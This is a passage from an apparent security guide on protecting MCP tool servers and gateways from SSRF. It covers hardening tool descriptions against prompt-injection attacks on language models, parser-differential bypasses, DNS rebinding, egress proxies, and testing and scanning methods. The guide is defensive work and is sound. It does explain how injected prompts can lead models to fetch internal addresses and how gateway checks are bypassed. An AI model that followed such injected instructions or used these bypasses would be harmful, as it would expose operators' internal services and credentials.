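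2. It rewrites the description to name that operation, the arguments at risk, the likely weaknesses and the kinds of request to reject.
3. Before each call, it asks the model to reconsider the user's intent, the chosen tool and the arguments.

The researchers wrote 792 attack prompts based on 53 known vulnerabilities in MCP servers and tried them on GPT-4o, a model from 2024. The table gives the share of attempts that succeeded.

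| Tool description | Without step 3 | With step 3 |
|---|---|---|
| Original | 56.61% | 2.19% |
| With a generic warning | 21.63% | 0.67% |
| With a warning about the wrong weakness | 9.89% | 0.17% |
| With SpellSmith's warning | 6.69% | 0.04% |

With the whole system in place, only one of the 792 prompts ever succeeded. Asking the model to think again accounts for most of that improvement. In the third row, a warning about the wrong weakness unexpectedly worked much better than a generic warning and nearly as well as one about the right weakness. This suggests that a specific warning makes the model more cautious in general, so it might also refuse harmless calls. The experiments didn't test this because they included no harmless calls.

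The results also provide little evidence about SSRF, which accounts for only three of the 53 vulnerabilities and has no separately reported success rate. The prompts used existing jailbreak methods, and none of the reported experiments involved an attacker who knew about the defence and tried to bypass it.

Even a very low attack success rate does not make the model a security boundary. If each attempt had an independent 0.04% chance of success, an attacker who made 1,000 attempts would succeed at least once with probability 1 − 0.9996¹⁰⁰⁰, or about 33%. The Coalition for Secure AI's *Model Context Protocol (MCP) Security* (2026) lists overreliance on the model as a separate threat. It warns developers against building overly permissive tools on the assumption that the model will use them safely, because prompt injection can manipulate even capable models and an operator may later switch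 to a weaker one. A caller who reaches the tool server directly bypasses the model and any checks it makes.

Better descriptions are still cheap and worth having. Of the 1,856 tool descriptions that Shi and colleagues collected, only 7% contained any security guidance.

### Relying on every tool server

The tool server both parses the URL and opens the socket, the operating system's handle for a network connection, so it can apply every check on the URL, the DNS answer and the redirects just before it uses them. The drawback is that every tool server author has to implement these checks correctly, and every operator has to install the fixes.

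Shi and colleagues measured how well that works. Four of the 41 repairs they could examine left the tool exploitable. A repair changed 204 lines of code on average and took 37 days to arrive. Unrepaired vulnerabilities had been public for an average of 92 days when the study ended.

One of their examples is Markdownify, an MCP server that converts web pages to plain text and would fetch internal addresses (CVE-2025-5276). Its patch limited URLs to `http` and `https` and tested whether the host was a private IP address. A user then commented that the new check could be bypassed in all the same ways as a similar check in the upstream project. The patched code also checked a parsed copy of the URL but passed the original to the converter, as the naive guard does.

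The main reason to use a gateway is that an organisation with 30 tool servers would otherwise have to look for such mistakes in 30 codebases and repeat the work after each update.

### What a gateway can decide

A gateway lets administrators write one policy for all the tools behind it. Because it can identify the caller, it can let a research agent read the public web while restricting a billing agent to the company's documentation. It can also enforce schemas that a tool server publishes but doesn't check. MuleSoft's *MCP Schema Validation Policy* describes a gateway setting that validates arguments against the tool's JSON Schema. With this setting on, the gateway itself also answers requests for the list of tools. A gateway that controls the list could show the model a narrower schema than the tool server's.

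The gateway doesn't connect to the URL itself. It can look up the host name, but the tool server will look it up again from another machine, which leaves the gap that DNS rebinding exploits. A redirect reaches the gateway only if the tool returns it instead of following it. Local tool servers may bypass the gateway, since a client can start one on the same machine and exchange messages with it directly.

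Sharing one gateway among many tools also makes a new kind of flaw possible. *Enterprise MCP gateway security in practice with agentgateway* (Guan, 2026) describes a flaw in the open-source gateway agentgateway that let a client start a session with a restricted server and then continue it through a more permissive route. The gateway applied the permissive route's policy but sent the call over the existing connection to the restricted server. The flaw has a severity score of 8.1, and version 1.4.0 fixes it by checking that the session and the route lead to the same server.

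### LangSec's case against monitors

In their 2011 report, Sassaman and colleagues criticise intrusion detection systems, which watch a vulnerable program's input and try to recognise attacks. Such a system has to predict what the program will do with each input, and if it predicts wrongly, it misses the attack. Bugs in the system itself may give the attacker another way in.

The monitor's developers therefore avoid the hard problem of making the vulnerable program validate its input, but the program keeps its original flaw. They also have to ensure that the monitor and the program interpret all input identically, which is hard too.

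Operating systems differ in how they reassemble the pieces of a network connection, and researchers concluded that a network monitor had to match the exact method of each machine it protected. According to Sassaman and colleagues, making the monitor more sophisticated doesn't help much, because a more complex model of the protected program is harder to match to the program's real behaviour.

A gateway that inspects a tool call and forwards the original bytes is this kind of monitor. Its owner doesn't control the tool server's parser, so the gateway and the server may parse the same call differently.

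Guan found that agentgateway, to save memory, applied its policy rules to only the beginning of a long message but forwarded the whole message to the server. A rule that rejected any message containing a certain text missed that text when enough padding came before it. Since version 1.4.0, a rule that requires the complete body of an oversized message fails to evaluate.

That change doesn't block the message if the rule is a "Deny" rule, because a Deny rule has no effect when it fails to evaluate. The documentation recommends "Allow" or "Require" rules when a failure must block the call. The address guards in auth-fetch-mcp and mcp-fetch failed open in the same way.

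### Two readings of one JSON message

Even when the gateway reads the whole message, it may read it differently from the tool server. A JSON object pairs names, called keys, with values. The JSON standard doesn't settle what a parser should do if a key appears twice:

```json
{
  "name": "fetch",
  "arguments": {
    "url": "https://docs.example.com/billing",
    "url": "https://other.example/"
  }
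}
```

If the gateway's parser keeps the first value and the tool server's parser keeps the last, the gateway approves the URL for the company's documentation, but the tool fetches `other.example`. Both URLs are plain and valid, so a strict URL grammar doesn't prevent this.

Bishop Fox surveyed 49 JSON parsers in 2021. Seven kept the first value of a repeated key, according to Trail of Bits' *Unexpected security footguns in Go's parsers* (2025), and most of the others kept the last. None of the seven is the most common parser in its language, so two components will usually keep the same value. When they don't, it may be hard to get either parser changed. Jake Miller, who led the survey, told PortSwigger that nearly all these quirks are harmless within a single parser, so they don't count as vulnerabilities in that parser.

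Later studies automated the search for disagreements between parsers. *Cross-Language Differential Testing of JSON Parsers* (Möller, Weißberg and colleagues, 2024) compared 22 parsers written in five languages. Given only valid JSON, the parsers still differed in areas such as number precision and the handling of keys and values. Checking that a message is valid JSON therefore doesn't ensure that two parsers will read it the same way.

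Kivalo and Ginzboorg (2026), in *Cross-language fuzzing framework for JSON parsers*, found exploitable differences in 59.7% of the parser pairs they tested. This figure counts pairs that disagree about at least some malformed or ambiguous input, which an attacker can choose to send. It doesn't measure how often the parsers disagree about ordinary messages.

MCP's own software has had this problem. Go's standard JSON parser ignores case when it matches keys. Trail of Bits considers this the parser's most serious pitfall because the default parsers in other major languages are case-sensitive. NVD's *CVE-2026-27896 Detail*, an entry in the US government's vulnerability database, explains that MCP's Go SDK used this parser and so accepted `Method` in place of `method`. A gateway that looked for the exact name could miss a field that the tool server acted on.

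Version 1.3.1 replaced the parser in February 2026, but the new parser had a similar fault. Docker Scout's *GHSA-q382-vc8q-7jhj* reports that it treated a key with null characters at the end as the same key without them. If a message contained both, the parser used the value of whichever came last. Version 1.4.1 fixed this. The MCP kits for Python and TypeScript would have rejected the same messages, so a gateway and a tool server could differ on whether to accept a message even if both used official MCP software.

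### Forwarding a new message

The gateway can avoid having to match the tool server's reading of strange messages by never forwarding them. It recognizes the call, discards the original bytes and writes a new message:

```
1   function forward_call(bytes):
2       if bytes is longer than LIMIT:
3           return "refused"
4       message = parse_json_strictly(bytes)   // no duplicate keys or trailing text
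5       call = recognize(message)              // exact key names, no unknown keys
6       if either step failed:
7           return "refused"
8       body = write_json(call)
9       mcp_headers = write_headers(call)      // not the caller's copies
10      return send(tool_server, mcp_headers, body)
```

Line 5 includes the URL grammar, and line 8 writes out the URL from its parts. This design held up in Santos-Grueiro and Romero-Ruiz's experiments.

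The change makes the gateway's task much smaller. Let g(m) be the gateway's reading of a message m, and t(m) the tool server's. A gateway that forwards the original bytes needs

g(m) = t(m) for every message m that an attacker can send.

A gateway that writes its own messages needs its parser and the tool server's to agree only on the messages it can write. If those contain each key once, with the correct capitalization, and have only short strings and small integers as values, ordinary JSON parsers should all read them the same way. This answers most of Sassaman and colleagues' objection, because the tool server never receives bad input and the gateway no longer has to predict how the server would handle it.

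The gateway should also accept a narrower language than the tool server does. A third-party fetch tool may accept any URL, including those with user information, unusual ports or numeric hosts. The gateway can refuse all of these, so that flaws in how the tool handles them no longer matter for calls that come through the gateway.

A gateway has to parse messages strictly before it rebuilds them. Envoy AI Gateway rebuilt its messages, and GitLab's *GHSA-4gph-2hhr-5mwg* (2026) describes how this created a vulnerability. The gateway ignored case when matching keys. If a message contained a permitted tool under `name` and another tool under `Name`, an earlier component that followed the standard would read only the permitted one. Envoy took the other tool and wrote it into a new, valid message, so the tool server could not detect the problem.

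Refusing unknown keys on line 5 would have stopped the attack. Rebuilding in the earlier component would also have stopped it, because `Name` would never have reached Envoy. GitLab rates the flaw at only 3.7, and version 0.6.0 fixes it.

Line 9 writes the HTTP headers from the recognized call to keep them consistent with the body, because MCP's July 2026 revision copies some values into headers. The Model Context Protocol requires servers that process the body to reject a request whose headers and body differ, so a gateway that reads only the headers depends on the tool server to compare them. The protocol also forbids gateways to treat header values as trusted input for security decisions, because a model or a malicious client may have chosen them.

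A gateway that rebuilds requests must know every field that the protocol needs, and a protocol update can add more. In the July 2026 revision, for example, each request carries the protocol version and the client's identity and capabilities, so a gateway that kept only the tool name and arguments would break the request. Large numbers are another risk because, as Möller and colleagues note, a parser may read 12345678901234567 exactly, round it or cut it down to 4294967296. The gateway can refuse integers beyond 2⁵³ − 1, the limit that MCP sets for integers copied into headers.

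A gateway that turns a web API into tools makes HTTP requests itself, in addition to writing MCP messages, so it needs all the checks of a tool server. Guan reports that another researcher tested four such projects, Higress, agentgateway, LiteLLM and Unla, and found that all four let arguments alter parts of the request beyond their own fields. Agentgateway now encodes special characters in paths and queries and accepts only the headers declared in the API's description.

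### The protocol's own SSRF guidance

The Model Context Protocol's documentation also includes advice on SSRF for clients that fetch login-related URLs and, in a later addition, for authorization servers that fetch a client's metadata. As in internet standards, MUST marks an absolute requirement, and SHOULD marks a recommendation that a developer may set aside for a good reason.

| Measure | Keyword |
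|---|---|
| Consider SSRF risks and implement appropriate protections | MUST, for clients that run on a server |
| Require HTTPS in production | SHOULD |
| Block private and reserved address ranges | SHOULD |
| Apply the same checks to redirect targets | SHOULD |
| Consider an egress proxy | SHOULD, for operators of clients that run on a server |
| Avoid writing IP validation by hand | None |
| Beware of the gap between a DNS check and the connection, and consider IP pinning | None |

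The guidance's only MUST leaves developers to decide which protections are appropriate. Its warnings about hand-written validation and DNS have no such keyword, although several published bypasses come from ignoring one of them. The guidance doesn't mention fetch tools here, but the measures suit them equally well.

Developers should take the address ranges from IANA's registries, because the guidance's own list omits some, such as `100.64.0.0/10`.

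A framework can receive a CVE for skipping measures that the protocol's guidance mostly recommends rather than requires. CraftedSignal describes CVE-2026-45609, the flaw in mcp-security, as a failure to implement the protocol's SSRF protections.

### Enforcing the destination in the network

An egress proxy is a relay through which all outgoing requests must pass and which enforces rules about destinations. The protocol's guidance suggests Smokescreen, an open-source proxy from the payments company Stripe. For an `https` URL, a proxy of this kind works as follows:

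1. The tool's HTTP client extracts the host and port from the URL and asks the proxy to connect to them.
2. The proxy looks up the host and tests every address it gets back.
3. If the addresses pass, the proxy connects to one of them and relays the encrypted traffic.

This closes the DNS gap, because the proxy connects to an address it has just tested. If a redirect points to another host, the client requests a new connection, and the proxy checks that too. The proxy also receives the host that the client parsed from the URL, so it doesn't matter if a guard parsed a different one. The proxy can do all this for tools whose code the operator has never seen.

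The proxy can check only the traffic that reaches it. Some programs ignore proxy settings, so a firewall has to block every other route out of the tool server's machine. Requests to loopback addresses are harder to catch because they never leave the machine if the client connects directly, and many installations exempt them from the proxy. The operator can run the fetch tool in its own container so that no other service listens on its loopback address. Tool servers on employees' laptops need similar rules on each laptop.

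A proxy also has little information about why a tool is making a request. With `https`, it can read the host and port but not the path or content, so it can't distinguish a request for a page the user wanted from one that sends private data to the same site. It also can't distinguish between tools that share a proxy identity. A database tool may need an internal address that a web-reading tool must never reach, so the two should run separately, with different network rules.

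A plain firewall can block internal IP address ranges without a proxy, which is simple and strong protection for a tool that reads only public pages. It is a poor way to enforce a list of permitted websites, because their addresses change and one address may serve many sites.

### Protecting the metadata service

If a request still reaches the metadata service, the cloud provider's protections may stop the service from returning credentials. On Amazon's cloud, version 2 of the service requires a program to send a PUT request for a temporary token and include it in a header with each query. Google's and Microsoft's services require a fixed header. A fetch tool that sends only ordinary GET requests, with headers chosen by its developer, can't meet these requirements.

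Operators on Amazon's cloud also have to turn off version 1 wherever it is still available, because it answers a plain GET request. They can limit the token reply to one network hop, which normally keeps it from reaching a program in a container that has its own network.

These protections fail if the tool lets its caller choose the method and headers, as a general-purpose HTTP tool might. They also don't protect databases and other internal services. Operators should therefore give the tool server's machine only the cloud permissions it needs, or none, so that stolen credentials give an attacker little access. If the tool doesn't need the metadata service, operators can turn it off for that machine.

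### Which place stops which failure

For a fetch tool that reads public pages, network rules are the most urgent addition because they work even when the tool's own guard is faulty. A gateway is more useful for limiting what each agent may request. The table assumes a strict gateway that rebuilds messages, and an egress proxy with a firewall that blocks other routes. It has no column for the model, which might refuse any of these requests but can't be relied on to do so.

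| Failure | Tool server | Gateway | Network |
|---|---|---|---|
| Unusual spelling of an internal address | Stops it by comparing numbers | Stops it by refusing every IP literal | Stops it, unless loopback traffic skips the proxy |
| Two parsers find different hosts in a URL | Stops it with one shared parser | Stops it by rebuilding the URL | Stops it only if the host reached is forbidden |
| Duplicate or wrongly cased JSON keys | Stops it with a strict parser | Stops it by rebuilding the message | Stops it only if the host reached is forbidden |
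| DNS rebinding | Stops it with IP pinning | Can't see it | Stops it by testing the address it connects to |
| Redirect to an internal address | Stops it by refusing or rechecking redirects | Stops it only if the tool returns redirects to the caller | Stops it, unless loopback traffic skips the proxy |
| Internal address supplied during login | Not involved, since the client sends the request | Usually not involved | Stops it if the client also uses the proxy |
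| Private data hidden in a URL's path | Limits it by accepting only page identifiers | Limits it with a narrow grammar | Can't see the path in `https` requests |
| Harmful action on a permitted host | Stops it by restricting paths | Stops it by restricting paths | Can't see the path in `https` requests |

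## Testing a gateway before and after release

A guard can look correct in review and still let through requests it should block when it runs with a different library, proxy or network. Owners can find such failures by testing a copy of the whole system on a network with no route to real services. The copy should include the gateway, the tool servers and any egress proxy, all with their production settings.

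The tester should send calls directly to the gateway instead of asking a model to make them. Sun, Kang and colleagues (2026) found in *VIPER-MCP* that models often changed hostile arguments before passing them on, for instance by escaping characters or replacing an odd value with an ordinary one. A test that goes through a model can therefore pass because the model cleaned up the input, and another model might send the same input unchanged.

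| Step | Passes if | A failure shows as |
|---|---|---|
| 1. Inputs from the tool's grammar | The gateway forwards every valid URL unchanged and refuses every invalid one before any DNS lookup | A refused or altered valid URL, or a lookup for an invalid one |
| 2. Public conformance data | For each URL, the gateway either refuses it or finds the same host and port as the client | Two different hosts or ports for one URL |
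| 3. Published advisories | The system refuses each published input for the expected reason | An accepted input, or a refusal for an unrelated reason |
| 4. Addresses at the socket | Every connection goes to an address that the guard approved for that request | A connection with no matching approval |
| 5. Marker service | Nothing reaches the marker except the tester's own control connection | An entry in the marker's log, or its text in a tool's reply |

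### Generating inputs from the grammar

A grammar can produce inputs as well as recognize them. *Inferring Input Grammars from Code with Symbolic Parsing* (2025) calls this the textbook way to get test inputs that are valid but uncommon. For the documentation tool's grammar, a generator picks one of the three hosts, then one to six path segments, then one to 40 characters for each segment. It should deliberately include URLs at these limits, because if every segment count and length were equally likely, a URL with six segments of 40 characters would turn up about once in 25 billion attempts.

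The tester produces invalid inputs by starting with a valid URL and breaking one rule at a time. *Extremal Testing for Network Software using LLMs* (2025) describes a thorough version of this method. Language models wrote out the constraints on each part of a URL, and the researchers then generated one test for every member of each set of forbidden values.

The example grammar allows 37 characters in a segment, which leaves 91 of the 128 ASCII characters. The tester can put each of these except the slash in the middle of a short segment and expect a refusal. A slash there would only split the segment in two. The gateway should also refuse a URL that ends in any of the 91, including the slash. Testing the end catches a pattern whose `$` permits a final line break. These 181 tests take almost no time to run.

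The test network needs its own DNS resolver that logs every lookup. If the gateway looks up the hostname in an invalid URL before rejecting it, the caller still gets the right error message, but the log shows the lookup.

A test generator that uses the same grammar file as the gateway cannot find mistakes in the grammar. If the author mistyped a host name, both programs will use the wrong name and every test will pass. Someone else should write a few dozen URLs and expected decisions by hand, based on what the tool is meant to do.

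Some older tools have no written grammar. *Inferring Input Grammars from Code with Symbolic Parsing* describes a tool that can extract one from the code of C programs that use a common type of hand-written parser. The extracted grammar describes what the parser accepts, which may differ from what its programmer intended. One of the paper's examples is a JSON parser that accepts text the JSON standard forbids. Reading an extracted grammar is a good way to find such differences before writing a stricter grammar.

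### Running the public conformance data

Browser developers share a test suite for the URL Standard. According to the README in Chromium's copy, the suite's main data file can be used to test any URL parser. Each test case contains an input, sometimes a base URL, and either the parts that a parser should find or a note that parsing should fail.

The expected results are for a parser, and a gateway shouldn't try to match all of them, because the URL Standard accepts many odd URLs that a strict gateway should refuse. A gateway passes if it either refuses the URL or finds the same host and port as the client. The tester can check this without the client's source code by sending the URL straight to the tool server and reading the resolver's log to see which name the client looked up. If the host is an IP literal, the connection log shows the address.

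The gateway should refuse every test case that should fail to parse under the standard. The cases with a base URL are useful for testing redirects, because a client combines a relative `Location` header with the current URL in the same way.

Testers should download the data from the original project. One copy in Firefox's source code, shown on Searchfox, begins with a note that it has the "failing tests removed". A team that used such a copy would miss the cases most likely to reveal a disagreement.

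A parser that follows RFC 3986 will differ from the expected results in many places. The team can save its parser's output for every case and compare it with the new output after each upgrade.

A fixed file also contains only the cases that somebody thought of. In property-based testing, the developer instead states a rule that should hold for every input, and a program generates inputs to try to break it. Keles (2026), in *Ephyra*, used this method and found 12 bugs in ada-url, the URL parser in Node.js. One of the tests generates URLs that ada-url returns unchanged and checks that a reference parser does the same. A similar rule can be tested on a gateway that uses the example grammar, since every URL the grammar accepts should come out unchanged.

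### Turning advisories into regression tests

A regression test checks that an old fault has not come back. For each relevant advisory, the team records its number, the input it published and the behaviour that a sound system should have. The published input is enough, and the team doesn't need to devise new attacks. The flaws in this table each lead to a different kind of test:

| Advisory | What the test requires |
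|---|---|
| CVE-2026-49857, auth-fetch-mcp | The guard refuses a mapped loopback address after the URL parser has rewritten it |
| CVE-2026-80347, mcp-fetch | The guard refuses an internal IPv6 literal in brackets, and any name whose lookup returns no address |
| CVE-2026-25960, vLLM | Every function that downloads a URL either refuses it or contacts the host that the check found |
| CVE-2026-14540, MCP Toolbox | A redirect from a permitted host does not lead to an internal address |
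| CVE-2026-18905, ContextForge | The gateway refuses a call to a registered tool if its host name now resolves to a private address |
| GHSA-4gph-2hhr-5mwg, Envoy AI Gateway | The gateway refuses a message with two keys that differ only in capitalization |

A test can pass for the wrong reason. If the test network's DNS is down, every request for a host name fails and the guard appears to have blocked them all. Each test should therefore check that the guard refused the request for the expected reason, such as "address not permitted". The team should also run each test once against a guard that has the flaw the test targets, such as a copy of the naive guard on the isolated network, to confirm that the test fails there.

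To find flaws in address checks, the team should test the edges of each forbidden range as well as the published address. For `172.16.0.0/12`, the guard should refuse `172.16.0.0` and `172.31.255.255` but permit `172.15.255.255` and `172.32.0.0`. These tests call the address function directly, so they open no connections.

### Checking the address at the socket

The tests so far mostly look at decisions. The next step compares each decision with the connection that follows it. The tester wraps the function that opens connections, so that it first checks the address against a record of approvals:

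```
1  when the guard approves addresses for request r:
2      approved[r] = addresses
3
4  when the program connects to address a for request r:
5      assert a is in approved[r]
6      assert second_check(a)      // same policy, different library
```

Every redirect counts as a new request and needs its own approval. Otherwise, a client could follow a redirect using the approval for the original page. Line 5 tests whether the tool pins addresses correctly. Line 6 detects a guard that approves a forbidden address and then connects to that same address.

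The test resolver supplies the difficult cases:

- a name that resolves to a permitted address at the first lookup and a forbidden one at the second
- a name with a permitted and a forbidden address in the same answer
- a name with a permitted IPv4 address and a forbidden IPv6 address
- a permitted page that redirects to a forbidden address, either directly or through a second permitted page

A guard for the public web accepts only globally reachable addresses, which most test networks don't use. Adding an exception to the guard would mean testing code that differs from production. A better option is to give the test servers public addresses that the organisation owns. Because the test network is isolated, the traffic can't reach the real machines at those addresses.

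Wrapping one function may also miss connections, such as those a headless browser opens in another process. The tester should therefore record all traffic leaving the tool server's container and compare it with the approvals. Any connection that appears in the network record but not in the wrapper's record has bypassed the guard.

### Placing a marker that no call should reach

The last step tests the whole system from outside. The tester sets up a harmless service at addresses the tool must never contact, including the tool server's loopback address, a private address and the metadata service's usual address. The service returns a random string and logs every connection. The tester then reruns all the earlier tests and checks that the log is empty and that the string does not appear in any tool reply.

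*Exposed by Design* (2026), a security assessment of MCP servers on the public internet, used a similar signal. For tools that accept a URL, the researchers included an endpoint they controlled among the destinations, so they could see whether the server had contacted it. In one confirmed case of SSRF, the server took 11.9 seconds to answer instead of the normal 0.3. A tester should compare response times too, because a refusal that takes much longer than usual may mean that the tool tried to connect first.

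The marker has to log connections as well as completed web requests, because an `https` client that rejects the marker's certificate has still connected to a forbidden address.

An empty log doesn't show that the guard worked if the marker was broken or unreachable. Before each run, the tester should connect to the marker from the tool server's machine with a separate program and confirm that the log records the connection. A firewall that blocks internal addresses will block this check too, so the tester can run the tests first without the firewall rule, to test the guard, and then with it, to test the network. The gateway can also hide a faulty guard in the tool server behind it, so the tester can send some calls straight to the tool server to see whether its guard works alone.

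### Research tools for finding unknown flaws

The five steps mainly cover known failures. Researchers have built tools that search for new ones, and a team can run several of these tools on its own code.

Differential fuzzing gives the same generated input to several programs and looks for differences in what they do. The URL fuzzer by Kallus and Smith starts with 200 URLs from the test suite of WebKit, the browser engine behind Safari, and repeats these steps:

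1. It runs a URL through all the parsers and records which parts of their code execute.
2. If an earlier URL produced the same record, it discards this one.
3. If some parsers accept the URL and others reject it, or if they all accept it but find different parts, it reports the URL.
4. Otherwise, it makes small changes to the URL and puts the results back in the queue.

The changes include inserting, deleting or replacing a byte, and swapping one grammatical part of the URL for another. Earlier fuzzers that used execution records in this way compared only whether the programs succeeded or failed, so they would have missed the vLLM flaw, where both parsers accepted the URL.

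By late May 2023, ten of the bugs Kallus and Smith had reported were patched: four in urllib3, three in rfc3986 and three in Python's standard library. The researchers patched eight of the ten themselves. Several parsers had converted port numbers with a general-purpose function that accepts more than plain digits. The fuzzer can ignore differences that a standard permits, such as whether a parser keeps a password. For SSRF, a team can limit the comparison to the host and port that the gateway's parser and the client's parser each find. *The HTTP Garden* (2024) applies differential fuzzing to whole HTTP requests, which is useful for a gateway that writes its own headers.

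Static analysis examines code without running it. Artemis, the PHP detector by Ji and colleagues, follows data from user input to functions that send requests. In 250 applications, it found 207 vulnerable paths and raised 15 false alarms, a precision of 93.2%. Phan, the best of the five existing tools they compared, found 88 vulnerable paths and raised 156 false alarms with its standard list of functions.

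Much of Artemis's improvement comes from recognizing when an attacker can't choose the host. It ignores a path through the program if the user's text ends up only after the host in the URL. It also translates the program's text checks into logical constraints and uses a solver to determine whether any ordinary URL could satisfy them. For example, no URL can pass a check that forbids slashes. This second technique reduced false alarms from 35 to 15. Five of the remaining 15 were debugging features that send arbitrary requests on purpose, and only someone who knows the application can judge whether they are acceptable.

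A detector with high precision can still miss flaws. The 207 paths are only the ones Artemis reported, so they don't measure how many it missed. A clean result is therefore weaker evidence than a confirmed flaw. The analyser also has to support the tool's programming language.

SSRFuzz, by contrast, runs the application. In *Where URLs Become Weapons*, Wang, Chen and colleagues (2024) first tested 2,101 PHP functions and found 86 that can send requests. Their tool then traces which inputs reach those functions and sends test values through those inputs. It found 28 SSRFs, 25 of them previously unreported, in 27 applications. A team that works in another language can repeat the first step by testing which library functions open connections, instead of relying on the functions' names.

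VIPER-MCP combines both methods for MCP servers in Python, JavaScript and TypeScript. It uses static analysis to find a possible route from a tool's argument to a dangerous function, then has a model try to trigger the flaw on a running copy. Sun and colleagues scanned 39,884 repositories and confirmed 106 new vulnerabilities, 67 of which have CVE numbers so far. These include command injection and path traversal as well as SSRF, so they don't measure how common SSRF is. The researchers also compared VIPER-MCP with two other scanners:

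| Scanner | False alarms on 130 safe servers | Missed out of 130 vulnerable servers |
|---|---|---|
| VIPER-MCP | 0 | 10 |
| Cisco's MCP Scanner | 32 | 95 |
| MCPSafetyScanner | 56 | 83 |

This comparison favours VIPER-MCP, because it had discovered 67 of the vulnerable servers itself. The ten it missed contained types of flaw it doesn't check for, so they were presumably all among the other 63. It missed about 16% of those 63, which is still far better than its rivals' overall results.

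The choice of model can also cause such a scan to miss flaws. When Claude Haiku 4.5 wrote and judged the attacks, VIPER-MCP triggered flaws in at most two of the 130 vulnerable servers, because the model refused to help. With GPT-5.4 mini, it triggered flaws in at least 83. A team should therefore test any model-driven scanner on a server with a known flaw before trusting a clean report.

A VIPER-MCP scan takes about 15 minutes per server on average, so an organisation with 30 tool servers could check them all overnight. The scan examines only the tools, so it does not replace tests of the gateway.

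### What 10,000 passing tests prove

Suppose a gateway handles 10,000 random inputs without a failure. If its true failure rate on such inputs is p, the chance of this happening is (1 − p)¹⁰⁰⁰⁰. Setting that chance to 5% gives the highest failure rate that is still plausible at 95% confidence:

p = 1 − 0.05^(1/10,000) ≈ 0.0003, or 0.03%.

When testing finds no errors, a rough upper bound on the true error rate is 3 divided by the number of tests. For example, VIPER-MCP raised no false alarms on 130 servers, which is consistent with a true false-alarm rate of up to about 2.3%.

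The bound holds only for inputs drawn at random in the same way as the tests. An attacker chooses inputs, and needs only one that works. Two faulty address guards show how much this matters when the tests are random IPv4 addresses:

| What the guard forgot | Share of all IPv4 addresses | Chance that 10,000 random tests find it |
|---|---|---|
| The shared range `100.64.0.0/10` | 1 in 1,024 | Over 99.99% |
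| Azure's service address, `168.63.129.16` | 1 in 4.3 billion | About 1 in 430,000 |

The second guard would almost certainly pass, and its failure rate really is far below 0.03%. But Azure's address is public knowledge, so an attacker could use it on the first attempt. More random tests would hardly help, but a single test from a list of known internal addresses would find the fault.

Fuzzing can also provide an estimate of how much remains unexplored. *STADS* (2018) treats each new path through a program as a newly discovered species and estimates the chance that the next input will find another. The simplest estimate is one divided by the number of inputs since the last discovery, so 2,000 inputs without a new path give 0.05%. This estimate swings widely because it falls with every input that finds no new path and jumps after each discovery. It can help a team decide when to stop a fuzzing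 run, but it too describes only the inputs that the fuzzer tends to produce.

Keles found that a coding agent used to improve a test generator can raise a score without making the tests any better at finding bugs. A rising score is therefore no reason for a team to drop its hand-written cases.

### Deciding equivalence instead of sampling

Testing can't cover every URL, but a program can compare two regular expressions across all possible inputs, so the result holds for any input an attacker chooses.

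Real expressions use large character sets such as Unicode, which would make a simple table of transitions enormous. *Symbolic Algorithms for Language Equivalence and Kleene Algebra with Tests* (2014) describes a method that stores transitions compactly. *A Symbolic Decision Procedure for Symbolic Alternating Finite Automata* (2016) extends this kind of comparison to expressions combined with "and", "or" and "not".

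Such combinations are useful whenever someone edits a grammar. When a team adds the optional language code to the documentation tool's grammar, for example, a checker can decide whether

new = old ∪ (old followed by `?lang=` and two lowercase letters).

If the editor also loosened the host rule by mistake, the checker produces a URL that the new grammar accepts but the team never intended to allow. Sampling might never generate that URL.

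For whole tool calls, the team can compare JSON Schemas. *Type Safety with JSON Subschema* (Habib, Shinnar and colleagues, 2019) describes a checker that tests whether every document valid under one schema is also valid under another. It returned a correct result for 94% of 8,548 pairs of real schemas and no result for the rest. A team should treat a missing result as a failed check. The checker was written for an older version of JSON Schema that has all the keywords in the documentation tool's schema.

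A gateway's schema should normally be narrower than the tool server's. If the checker confirms this, the server's schema accepts everything that the gateway's schema accepts. Running the check in both directions shows whether the schemas are equivalent. After an update, the team can also check that the new gateway schema accepts nothing that the old one rejected.

These methods work only if the team has both definitions and they are regular expressions in the strict sense. Some programming languages add features that go beyond regular languages, such as requiring a later part to repeat an earlier one. The running code must also apply the expressions as the checker assumes, to the whole string and after the same decoding. The proof doesn't cover a third-party URL library, a DNS answer or a redirect, so the socket and marker tests are still necessary.

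### Logging, upgrades and repairs after release

The gateway should log every refusal with the time, the caller, the tool, the rule that failed and the gateway's version. If the gateway refuses several internal addresses in one conversation, an attacker may have planted an instruction. If it suddenly refuses many callers' requests for the same part of a website, the grammar is probably out of date.

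A refused URL may contain a password or data that an attacker was trying to steal. The ordinary log can record only the host and the rule the URL broke, while the full URL goes in a store that few people can read. The logging code should also encode line breaks and other control characters, so that an attacker can't use a URL to forge a log entry.

Refusals show only the attacks the guard caught. A successful bypass looks like a normal accepted call, so the tool server or egress proxy should also log the address of every connection. A nightly job can check those addresses with a different library from the one the guard uses. If the job finds a forbidden address, the team should investigate it as a possible breach.

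The team should rerun the whole procedure whenever a URL parser or HTTP library changes. Each bug fix in a parser changes how it reads some URLs, even if the new reading is more correct. A parser change may not appear in the tool's own list of dependencies. For example, Node.js includes ada-url, so upgrading Node.js can replace the parser. The saved outputs from the conformance data make such changes easy to find, and a person should review any case where the parsed host or port has changed. Changes to proxy settings, the network or the version of MCP are also good reasons to repeat the tests.

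A repair to a guard needs as much scrutiny as the original code. The guard in mcp-fetch-server needed a second repair a year after the first, and vLLM's maintainers fixed their check for one client but not for another. Someone other than the author should review the patch. The reviewer can start by running the new regression test on the old version to confirm that it fails there, and should then find every function that sends requests and confirm that each one uses the repaired check. After that, the reviewer should run all five steps, because a patch can block the exact input in an advisory and still accept the same address written another way.
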